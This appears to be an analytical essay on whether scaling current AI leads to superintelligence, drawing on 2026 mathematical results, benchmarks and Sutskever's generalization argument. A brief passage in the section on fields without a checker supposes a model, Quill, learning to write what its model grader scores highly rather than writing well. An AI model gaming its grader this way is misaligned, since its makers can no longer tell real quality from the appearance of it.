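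OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of several famous problems, asking some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. Partway through, it also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

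The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, about 13 million each. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. A company that spends $10 billion on computing in three months could afford a hundred times as much computing, though nobody knows what that would achieve.

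The agents made a major advance, but within an approach that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. The approach builds a singularity (the point at which the speed becomes infinite) out of an infinite series of layers, each of which is a well-behaved flow. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces became rough when combined, so the two mathematicians' results fell short of the official problem. Quanta Magazine describes getting a smooth force as the remaining hurdle, and this seems to be the AI's new contribution. Credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleges that OpenAI heard about unpublished progress by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and then adopted their method. OpenAI denies this.

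On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid.

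Much less is known about how this proof came about. Alpöge says in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds more like a collaboration than OpenAI's swarm does. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much compute was used. Claude had failed at the same problem in August, though Anthropic reported that it found a smaller result along the way. It is unclear how much a better model, more compute or Alpöge's guidance contributed to the later success.

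The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. If so, the proof should contain the kind of ideas that some people think AI cannot have. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it does.

OpenAI released a third important result on November 24, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a hundred shops from ten warehouses. Earlier methods were already efficient in theory, but their guaranteed maximum number of steps depends on how many digits the numbers have. For a strongly polynomial method, that maximum depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Nobody had known whether such a method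 existed, and the researcher Sophie Huiberts had counted finding one among the two big open problems in optimization. The algorithm may not change much in practice, because the older methods are already fast on ordinary problems.

These results came much sooner than most people expected. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Professional-level forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adds that people could previously suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is harder to believe about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign.

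The results are evidence against a narrow reading of Sutskever's view, in which bigger versions of current systems would mainly do familiar tasks better. They are weaker evidence that scale alone is enough. OpenAI has said little about how it trained the internal model and may have used new methods. People also chose the problems and steered the work.

### Whether swarms add up to superintelligence

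The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that going from OpenAI's 10,000 agents to a million, or a billion, will probably not produce superintelligence with today's models. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. More agents get through a large number of problems faster, but in the experiments he reviewed, adding agents helped much less with harder problems, and the gains shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop.

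Naam compares these measurements with the gains from extra agents assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The assumed gains are far larger, and when he extends both sets of curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. He also cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing up work could change the results.

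The Navier–Stokes proof fits his argument fairly well, although it looks like a counterexample. OpenAI says it decided to try the problem because of a "step change" in the model's performance. Nobody has reported trying Navier–Stokes with 100 agents running the same model, or with 10,000 running an older one, so the number of agents may have mattered less than the quality of each agent.

However, speed and intelligence are harder to separate than Naam's argument suggests. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about 100 years of work. If a single agent could have found the proof in a century, the swarm added only speed, but without that speed nobody would have had the proof. Genewein and colleagues include time in their definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to beat thousands of experts who have ten years. On that definition, a very fast swarm of excellent mathematicians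 could come close to superintelligence in mathematics, but it would still fail on any problem that requires an idea none of its members could have.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, are more hopeful about groups. They expect that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They argue mainly by analogy with the history of life, in which cooperation produced major advances, from many-celled organisms to human culture. The analogy has some force, since people built modern science without larger brains than their ancestors had. But human groups draw on members with different experiences, while 10,000 copies of one model have all had the same training.

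Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that how much research a society can usefully do at once depends on its methods for coordinating research, which can improve. OpenAI's use of Codex to pass ideas between groups is a simple example. The possibility of better coordination could reconcile the two sides. Naam's curves measure research under current methods, so they are a reason to doubt forecasts based on the number of agents, but they don't show a permanent limit.

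### Fields without a checker

All three ways of using compute work best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt, a model reasoning at length has to detect its own mistakes, and a large group of agents needs a way to choose among thousands of proposals. Lean's proof checker meets all three needs in mathematics. A person only has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

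Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," which he thinks includes making better AI. Much of programming, engineering and chip design can be tested in this way. Williams considers the possibility that the ability does not extend much beyond testable tasks, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

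Khatri and colleagues found that gains from practice don't always carry over to other tests, even within mathematics. Their model usually did better on a separate competition as it improved on its practice problems. But when they trained it on small batches of problems at a time, its scores on outside tests stopped rising early, while its scores on problems like the practice ones kept improving. Larger batches avoided this. So whether practice carries over can depend on how developers set up the training, and they can miss a failure if they test only on familiar tasks.

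In the mathematical projects, the AI systems had become superhuman at the part of the work that a program could grade, but their exposition was worse than a good graduate student's. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is clear. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read," and he apologized that one of their September papers was "AI slop." The Riemann proof came without a conventional paper, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages.

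When no program can grade a task, developers can use another model as the grader, for instance to mark an essay against a list of criteria. This gives Quill something to practise on, but Quill may learn to write what the grader scores highly instead of writing well, and its makers cannot easily tell the difference. Other fields have a reliable grade that takes too long to arrive. A shop's accounts show whether its manager did a good job, but only after months of trading. If Quill needs 64 attempts at each task, as it did with the faulty programs, its makers would need 64 shops for a year. They could simulate the shops and get the results in an afternoon, but how well Quill learned to run a real shop would then depend on how closely the simulated customers resembled real ones.

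## The case that current models lack something scale will not supply

A new shop manager usually learns the job within months, in one shop, without anyone grading 64 attempts. Sutskever thinks that models need far more practice because they lack a good way of learning, and that making them bigger will not provide one. He gave the argument in pieces during his interview with Patel. Put in order, it has five steps:

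1. Models do much better on tests than in real work.
2. This is because they generalize far worse than people.
3. People learn quickly and reliably even in fields such as mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped.
4. People must therefore have a better way of learning, and not only better inborn knowledge.
5. More of the present recipe will not give models that way of learning.

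### Tests and real work

Sutskever's example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first one. He found this hard to reconcile with the models' results on difficult tests, and he thought their economic impact was far smaller than those results would suggest.

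In 2025, a METR experiment provided good evidence for such a gap. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, reported in early 2026, programmers from the original group seemed to take about 18% less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

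The mathematics of 2026 is stronger evidence that the gap has narrowed. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were problems mathematicians were actually working on, so developers had no known answers with which to prepare a model. The first step is therefore out of date for mathematics and much of programming. It may still hold in fields where nobody can quickly check the work, which would be enough for Sutskever's argument.

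### The two students

Models can do better on tests than at work for several reasons. The model may lack information about the job that a colleague would have picked up, or the company may be slow to reorganize around it. Sutskever suggested, half seriously, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. If so, developers might only need to train them more carefully.

Sutskever put more weight on poor generalization, which he illustrated with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate variations. He said the second student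 has "it," a quality he remembered from someone he had studied with.

The story illustrates his view well but is weak evidence for it. We expect the second student to do well later because doing so well after 100 hours is a sign of talent. The other student's extra 9,900 hours did no harm, and may have taught something useful outside competitions. Researchers have to measure whether a model's practice carries over. Khatri and colleagues found that this depended partly on training settings. In 2026, models that had presumably practised mostly on problems with known answers went on to prove open theorems, so their practice did carry over, at least within mathematics.

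"Generalization" also has several meanings here. Patel distinguished how many examples a learner needs from how easily someone can teach it without grading every attempt. Sutskever added robustness, meaning that a skill still works when circumstances change slightly. Models could be catching up with people on one of these but not the others.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness with questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people had got it right. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. The finished exam has 544 questions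 in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best averaged 86% on this measure, and the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

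Some drop was bound to happen. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and if its mistakes had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did better because it made nearly all its mistakes on a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. The other strong models' mistakes were also clustered. When one of the top 12 failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. This looks like the uneven generalization that Sutskever describes, since a person who can do three versions of an easy task can usually do the fourth.

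However, the exam does not show that people are more reliable. The human testers, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, slightly below the average single-try score of each of the 12 best models. Nobody asked them to answer the variants or to answer the same question more than once. If their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. The exam also consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

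### Learning something new

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measures how well a system learns from a few examples. The early versions use grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The history of the first version of ARC-AGI supports Sutskever. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in pretraining. An early version of the reasoning model o3 then scored 76% in December 2024. Base models with no extra reasoning still did poorly on the test in March 2026. More pretraining hardly raised scores. The large gain came from a new method, although the companies found it while working within the existing approach.

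Progress since then has been very fast. The best entry in the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Players score better if they need fewer actions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% that spring. The best models now do far better:

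| | Standard software | Company's own software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The company's software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July how much this helped GPT-5.6. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore credits the software for Astra's near-perfect result. That seems only partly right, because the software provides memory but the model still has to discover the rules. Even the lower score, 62.7%, would have been very surprising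 in the spring. The higher score is probably the fairer comparison with people, since they also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

The number of actions matters more to Sutskever's argument than the score, because it shows how much experience a player needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's software, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

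A model can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without a giant data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the benchmark's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single chip. The system uses a downloadable model whose parameters stay fixed during a game. The model tries a few actions at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out.

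Other comparisons from 2026 are more mixed:

- *Reason to Play* (2026) gave people and models unfamiliar video games. People typically needed between 46 and 124 steps to win a level for the first time. The best reasoning models solved nearly as many levels in about as many steps, while programs that learned each game by ordinary reinforcement learning needed 10 to 100 times more.
- *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games made for people. In most of the games where the models made any progress, they scored 10% to 30% as much as the median person and took 12 to 18 times as long. The study dates from February, before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3.
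- *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) used lessons on chess openings. The agents improved as they watched more videos but stayed below the human level, and people often needed only one good lesson. The human group was too small to be representative.

It is therefore no longer true that models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. The reply that learning within a prompt counts as fast learning holds for puzzles and games that take hours, have fixed rules and make it clear when the player has won. Developers could also have trained on the public ARC-AGI-3 games or similar ones, which would have made the hidden games more familiar to the models. But to learn a job that takes a year, a model would have to keep everything it learned in notes, and nobody has shown that notes can replace a year's experience.

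### What evolution could have supplied

People may not learn as quickly as they seem to if evolution had already supplied most of the ability. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever said that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had seen little of the world beyond his parents' house. Our ancestors needed good eyesight for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given us much of this ability.

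Mathematics and coding are different because human ancestors did not need them to survive. Sutskever argued that if people also learn these fields quickly and reliably, they may "just have better machine learning, period."

One reply is that pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people. On this view, it is unfair to compare a person's 100 hours of practice with a model's trillions of words, because the person's learning began hundreds of millions of years ago. Sutskever agreed that pretraining is meant to play the role of evolution, and also of childhood, but he saw big differences. He said a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes models make.

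The size of the genome supports him. It has about three billion letters worth two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Quill's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. So evolution cannot have passed down anything like the knowledge in a large model. It must mostly have passed down instructions for growing a brain that learns well, along with some built-in sense of what matters. Sutskever mentioned a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage. The patient could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever was unsure whether pretraining could supply what this man had lost.

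But evolution found those instructions by trial and error, so perhaps training can find something similar. A network that has to predict many kinds of text does better if it picks up the pattern of an unfamiliar passage as it reads. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its input seems to have arisen this way, and the results on new games look like a much stronger form of the same ability. Pretraining may therefore produce a way of learning as well as a store of knowledge. This reply partly succeeds, because pretraining produces a learner that does well over hours, while evolution produced one that keeps learning for decades.

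The argument from recent fields also has a weak point. Mathematics is too new for evolution to have adapted people to it directly, but people may learn it with much older abilities that evolution shaped for other purposes, such as language, planning and a sense of space.

People are not especially reliable in the recent fields either. When Kelly and colleagues gave people a larger set of candidate questions, the participants scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, and highest on visual ones, at 84%. The models had the opposite pattern, with 98% in mathematics and 83% in vision, and visual mistakes made up 73% of their wrong answers. The gap between people and models can be much larger on the hardest visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems, such as counting the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96%, while the best of six models,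 GPT-5.5, solved nine problems, or 11%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers to visual puzzles by cause. It attributed 53% to misperceiving the picture, 41% to failing to infer something the picture did not show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

On these tests, people keep their clearest advantage in visual problems, where Sutskever grants that evolution may explain it. That doesn't refute him, because he was talking about how people learn as well as how often they are right, and people still learn mathematics from a shelf of textbooks. But it removes some of the best evidence that people are superior in general. The visual gap may also be closing. On the strict measure of 16 correct answers, GPT-6 Astra got 74% of the visual families right, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a few months newer, got 90%. Longer reasoning helps much less with visual problems than with mathematics. When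 Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its score on the mathematical families fell from 97.5% to 55%, while its visual score fell only from 70% to 67%.

### Whether more scale would supply it

Sutskever's last step matters most for the hundredfold question, but he asserted it more than he argued for it. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out," and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years. He has ideas about the missing principle but said he could not discuss them freely. He also argued that because people learn well, a machine could too, which is reasonable but doesn't establish whether a larger version of current models would.

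DeepMind's scaling law supports him better than his own argument does. In that formula, a larger model can reach the same loss with less text because its limited size adds less error. Chinchilla's errors from size and data add up to 0.246, of which 0.163 comes from data. A model with a hundred times the parameters would have a size error of only 0.017, so it could match Chinchilla with a data error of 0.229, which it would reach after reading about 30% as much text. Even an infinitely large model would need 23%, or 13% with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

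Greater size alone would therefore make pretraining four to seven times as sample-efficient, and training on the same text several times might reduce the amount of text needed by another factor of about four. The gap between models and people is far larger. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Quill's training text is roughly 10,000 times as long. The comparison is rough, since children also see, touch and ask questions, and the formula describes only present training methods. But it suggests that scaling up those methods would not make pretraining nearly as sample-efficient as a child's learning.

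Scale does seem to help models learn new things after pretraining. In *Reason to Play*, the smallest Qwen model (9 billion parameters) solved half the levels, while the largest (397 billion) solved 80%. GPT-3 also learned much better from examples in its input than smaller models did. Larger models can therefore learn faster in use, even though their makers still have to train them on a vast amount of text. How much scale helps is unclear, because the newest models differ from older ones in training methods as well as size.

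Sutskever said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could reverse his argument. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so if each is equivalent to one parameter, a brain is about a hundred times as large as a model with a trillion parameters. If each does more, the difference is greater. Some of what looks like a better way of learning could then be the effect of a bigger network.

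Another reply is that slow learning doesn't matter if a machine can practise enough. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed human champions within days, while champions take years to reach their level. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. A company also pays for this practice only once, because it can copy the trained model as often as it likes.

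This reply holds in fields like mathematics, where practice is easy to get and a program can grade it, but not where experience is scarce, as with a new disease that has 40 known patients or a negotiation that will happen only once. If superintelligence means beating large groups of experts at virtually everything, a large volume of practice could take a machine a long way towards it, but the machine would still fall short in the cases where experience is scarce.

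### Sutton, LeCun and Marcus

Other well-known critics agree that scaling up language models is not enough, but they disagree with Sutskever and with one another about what is missing.

**Richard Sutton**, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks models lack goals and experience of their own. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. Nothing in the world corrects a model during ordinary use, so it cannot discover its mistakes and learn from them. He also said that the usual training method solves the problems it is given but gives no reason to expect good generalization to new ones.

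Supporters of scaling often quote Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton thinks language models may turn out to be another example of the methods that lose, because they rely on human text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards meets part of his objection, since the model acts and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. However, models in ordinary use still do not learn after training ends.

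**Yann LeCun**, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, thinks models lack an understanding of the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun thinks children learn from a lot of data that is richer than text, and that machines should learn to predict what happens in the world in abstract terms, without predicting every detail.

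The models' visual mistakes fit this account quite well. The account explains less about mathematics, which people born blind also learn, with far less sensory data. LeCun's older argument that errors must accumulate now looks weak. If every token has a small chance e of irreparably ruining an answer, an answer of n tokens avoids such an error with probability (1 − e)^n. With a chance of one in 10,000, an answer of 20,000 tokens would avoid one only 14% of the time. OpenAI's agents each wrote about 13 million tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, so models must be able to notice and repair many of their errors.

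**Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, thinks that neural networks lack explicit rules and stable models of the world, and so become unreliable outside the range of their training data. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it did not copy the final 1, though a person would have seen that the rule was to copy every digit. He recommends combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules. In 2025 he argued that models such as o3 and Grok 4 had improved partly by running computer code, which is such a combination.

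The mathematical proofs of 2026 also fit that description, since Lean is a symbolic program, but Lean only checked the steps that the networks had found. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact algebraic notation for the objects, rules and plans in each ARC-AGI-3 game. If networks can produce and use symbols this well on their own, developers may not need to build them in. Marcus could fairly answer that models still sometimes give the textbook answer to a familiar riddle when someone has changed the crucial detail. Kelly and colleagues attributed 8% of wrong answers either to this mistake or to accepting a false premise.

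Doubts about scaling like Sutskever's were common in the field when these arguments took shape. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now dated, because the respondents answered before nearly all of the results described here. The question also did not define "current approaches", so someone who took the phrase to mean pretraining alone could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reasoning models to succeed.

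## The research breakthroughs proposed

Sutskever has not disclosed his idea, but other researchers have published what they think is missing. Most propose some version of five abilities: learning on the job (continual learning), learning from few examples (sample efficiency), judging progress before a task ends, predicting what an action will do, and learning from experience instead of human text. These abilities overlap. For instance, a model that learned a job from a few mistakes would show both continual learning and sample efficiency.

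### Continual learning

Suppose Quill spends Monday working on a payroll program and discovers that the customer pays double overtime on public holidays. On Tuesday, Quill starts again with only whatever notes the surrounding program saved. With continual learning, it would remember the rule and get better at payroll programs in general.

In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel compared the present situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become.

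Further training on what Quill sees could teach it the holiday rule, but the parameters that would store the rule already help to store many other things, and changing them can damage the rest. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new trivia and then testing it on a different set of questions. Ordinary training of all the parameters cut its score on the other questions by 89%. Training only a small set of added parameters, a common method that needs fewer computing resources, cut it by 71%.

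The proposed method gives the model a large table of memory slots. For each batch of new facts, training changes only the slots that those facts use far more than ordinary text does. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on other questions fell by only 11%. This is a big improvement for learning facts, but learning a trade involves much more.

Google's "nested learning", which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in November 2025, changes the design of the network. An ordinary language model stores information in its parameters, which don't change after training, and in its record of the current input, which changes with every token. Nested learning adds blocks that update at various rates in between, so that information can pass from fast-changing memory into slower, more lasting memory.

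Google's demonstration model, Hope, had 1.3 billion parameters and averaged 57.2% on standard language and reasoning tests. A transformer of the same size scored 52.3%, and an earlier Google design called Titans scored 56.8%. These scores show that the design works as a language model, but they are weaker evidence that it can keep learning after training, because the tests mostly measure what a model has learned by the time training ends.

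A convincing test would put a system in a real job for six months without engineers retraining it. The employer would then compare it with a fresh copy that has read all the notes the first copy took. If the experienced copy did much better, and had not become worse at other work, it would have learned something that notes cannot convey.

### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Some people doubt that continual learning needs a breakthrough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that it might not be a barrier. A model can already take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. A company could also give the model files to keep notes in, and regularly retrain it on what its copies have done.

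A million-token window is small for an agent on a long job. OpenAI's agents each wrote about 13 million tokens in at most 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or roughly 150,000 an hour. At that pace, an agent would fill the window in less than seven hours and write about 300 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. Long inputs also take up a lot of memory. A model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 330 kilobytes for every token of input, so a million tokens take up 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the parameters. Newer designs need less memory, but an agent on a long job still has to summarize its earlier work.

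Summaries work well for the holiday rule, which fits in a sentence, but less well for a skill that nobody can put into words, such as sensing that a customer's description of a fault is probably wrong.

Regular retraining already works in some products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the company described how it retrained this model several times a day, using data on which suggestions people accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day, and users accepted or rejected each suggestion within seconds. Quill's payroll customer might correct it a few dozen times a month.

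Retraining can therefore teach a model what many customers have in common, and notes can hold the facts about each one. Neither captures the unwritten skill that someone picks up from a few experiences in a particular place. This gap is smaller than Patel's saxophone story suggests, but it includes much of what makes experienced employees valuable. Retraining could close it only if a model could learn a great deal from very little data.

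### Learning from fewer examples

A learner has human-like sample efficiency if it needs about as few examples as a person to acquire the same skill. Pretraining falls well short of this. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), for example, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then asked who composed it. The models did no better than if they had never seen the statement. A person could answer after hearing it once. Models can make this inference when the statement is in their input, so the weakness is in how training stores information.

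Until recently, developers had little reason to fix this. Text was plentiful and compute was scarce, so it made sense to train on each text about once. Compute is now growing much faster than the supply of text, so researchers have begun to study how to train models when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first, but eventually the model memorized its training text and did worse on new text. They reduced this problem with weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that the model keeps only patterns the data repeatedly supports. The best setting was 30 times stronger than the usual one.

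They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up different accidental patterns from the text, and averaging weakens those while keeping what the models agree on. With unlimited compute, the combined method should match an ordinary recipe given 5.17 times as much text. They also trained a single model, one-eighth the group's size, that kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. In early 2026, the research group Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency when training on 100 million tokens, using a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total.

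That is roughly as many words as a child encounters, but a model trained on so little text falls far short of a 13-year-old's command of language. Cutting the text Quill needs tenfold would still leave it needing about a thousand times as much as a child. The Stanford result complicates the distinction between scale and research, because its method needs less text but far more compute. Scale can therefore provide some sample efficiency once researchers have found out how to use the extra compute.

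Pretraining research would succeed if it produced a model that learned from only as much experience as a child gets and could read, reason and hold a conversation about as well as the child. For practical purposes, it might be enough if a model pretrained on the whole internet could then learn a new trade from dozens of corrected attempts instead of thousands.

### Value functions

A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is likely to end. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, before the game ends, that something went wrong. In mathematics, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach and then conclude that it is hopeless. With a value function, the model could learn at that moment to avoid the decision it made a thousand steps earlier.

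For a task that ends in a pass or a fail, the value V of a partial attempt is the probability that it will end in a pass. Each step then earns the change in value that it causes:

signal for a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose Quill has a 40% chance of fixing the overtime fault when it starts. It finds the function that computes overtime, and the chance rises to 65%. It then decides to rewrite the customer's database, which lowers the chance to 15%, and the repair fails. The usual method would treat all these steps as bad, including finding the right function. The value function gives +0.25 for finding the function, −0.50 for deciding to rewrite the database, and −0.15 for the remaining steps.

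Many companies train reasoning models without a value function. DeepSeek's method, for example, has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each result with the group's average. Patel said DeepSeek's reason was that the value of an unfinished attempt is hard to learn, because a model often has a wrong idea, then goes back and changes something. Sutskever replied that this "sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning."

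Results from other laboratories partly support him. ByteDance's VAPO (2025) trained a value function alongside a 32-billion-parameter model, which then scored 60.4% on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition. The same model had scored 50% with the company's earlier method, which had no value function. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps that made success more likely. Their reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a sixth as many attempts as when they rewarded only the final answer.

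Sutskever ranked value functions below better generalization. He expects them to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but said that anything they can do, "you can do without, just more slowly."

This is true in principle, but the difference in speed can be huge. Suppose a task has ten steps, and Quill has a one-in-ten chance of getting each right. If it learns only from complete successes, it will need about ten billion attempts to get its first one. If a value function reliably grades each step, Quill can get past them one at a time in about a hundred tries. No company could afford ten billion attempts, so in practice the value function would make a new ability possible.

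But Quill also has to learn the value function. If it has never completed such a task, it has no examples of which positions lead to success, so it would need to apply judgment from other tasks. That again requires generalization, which may be why Sutskever treats it as the deeper problem.

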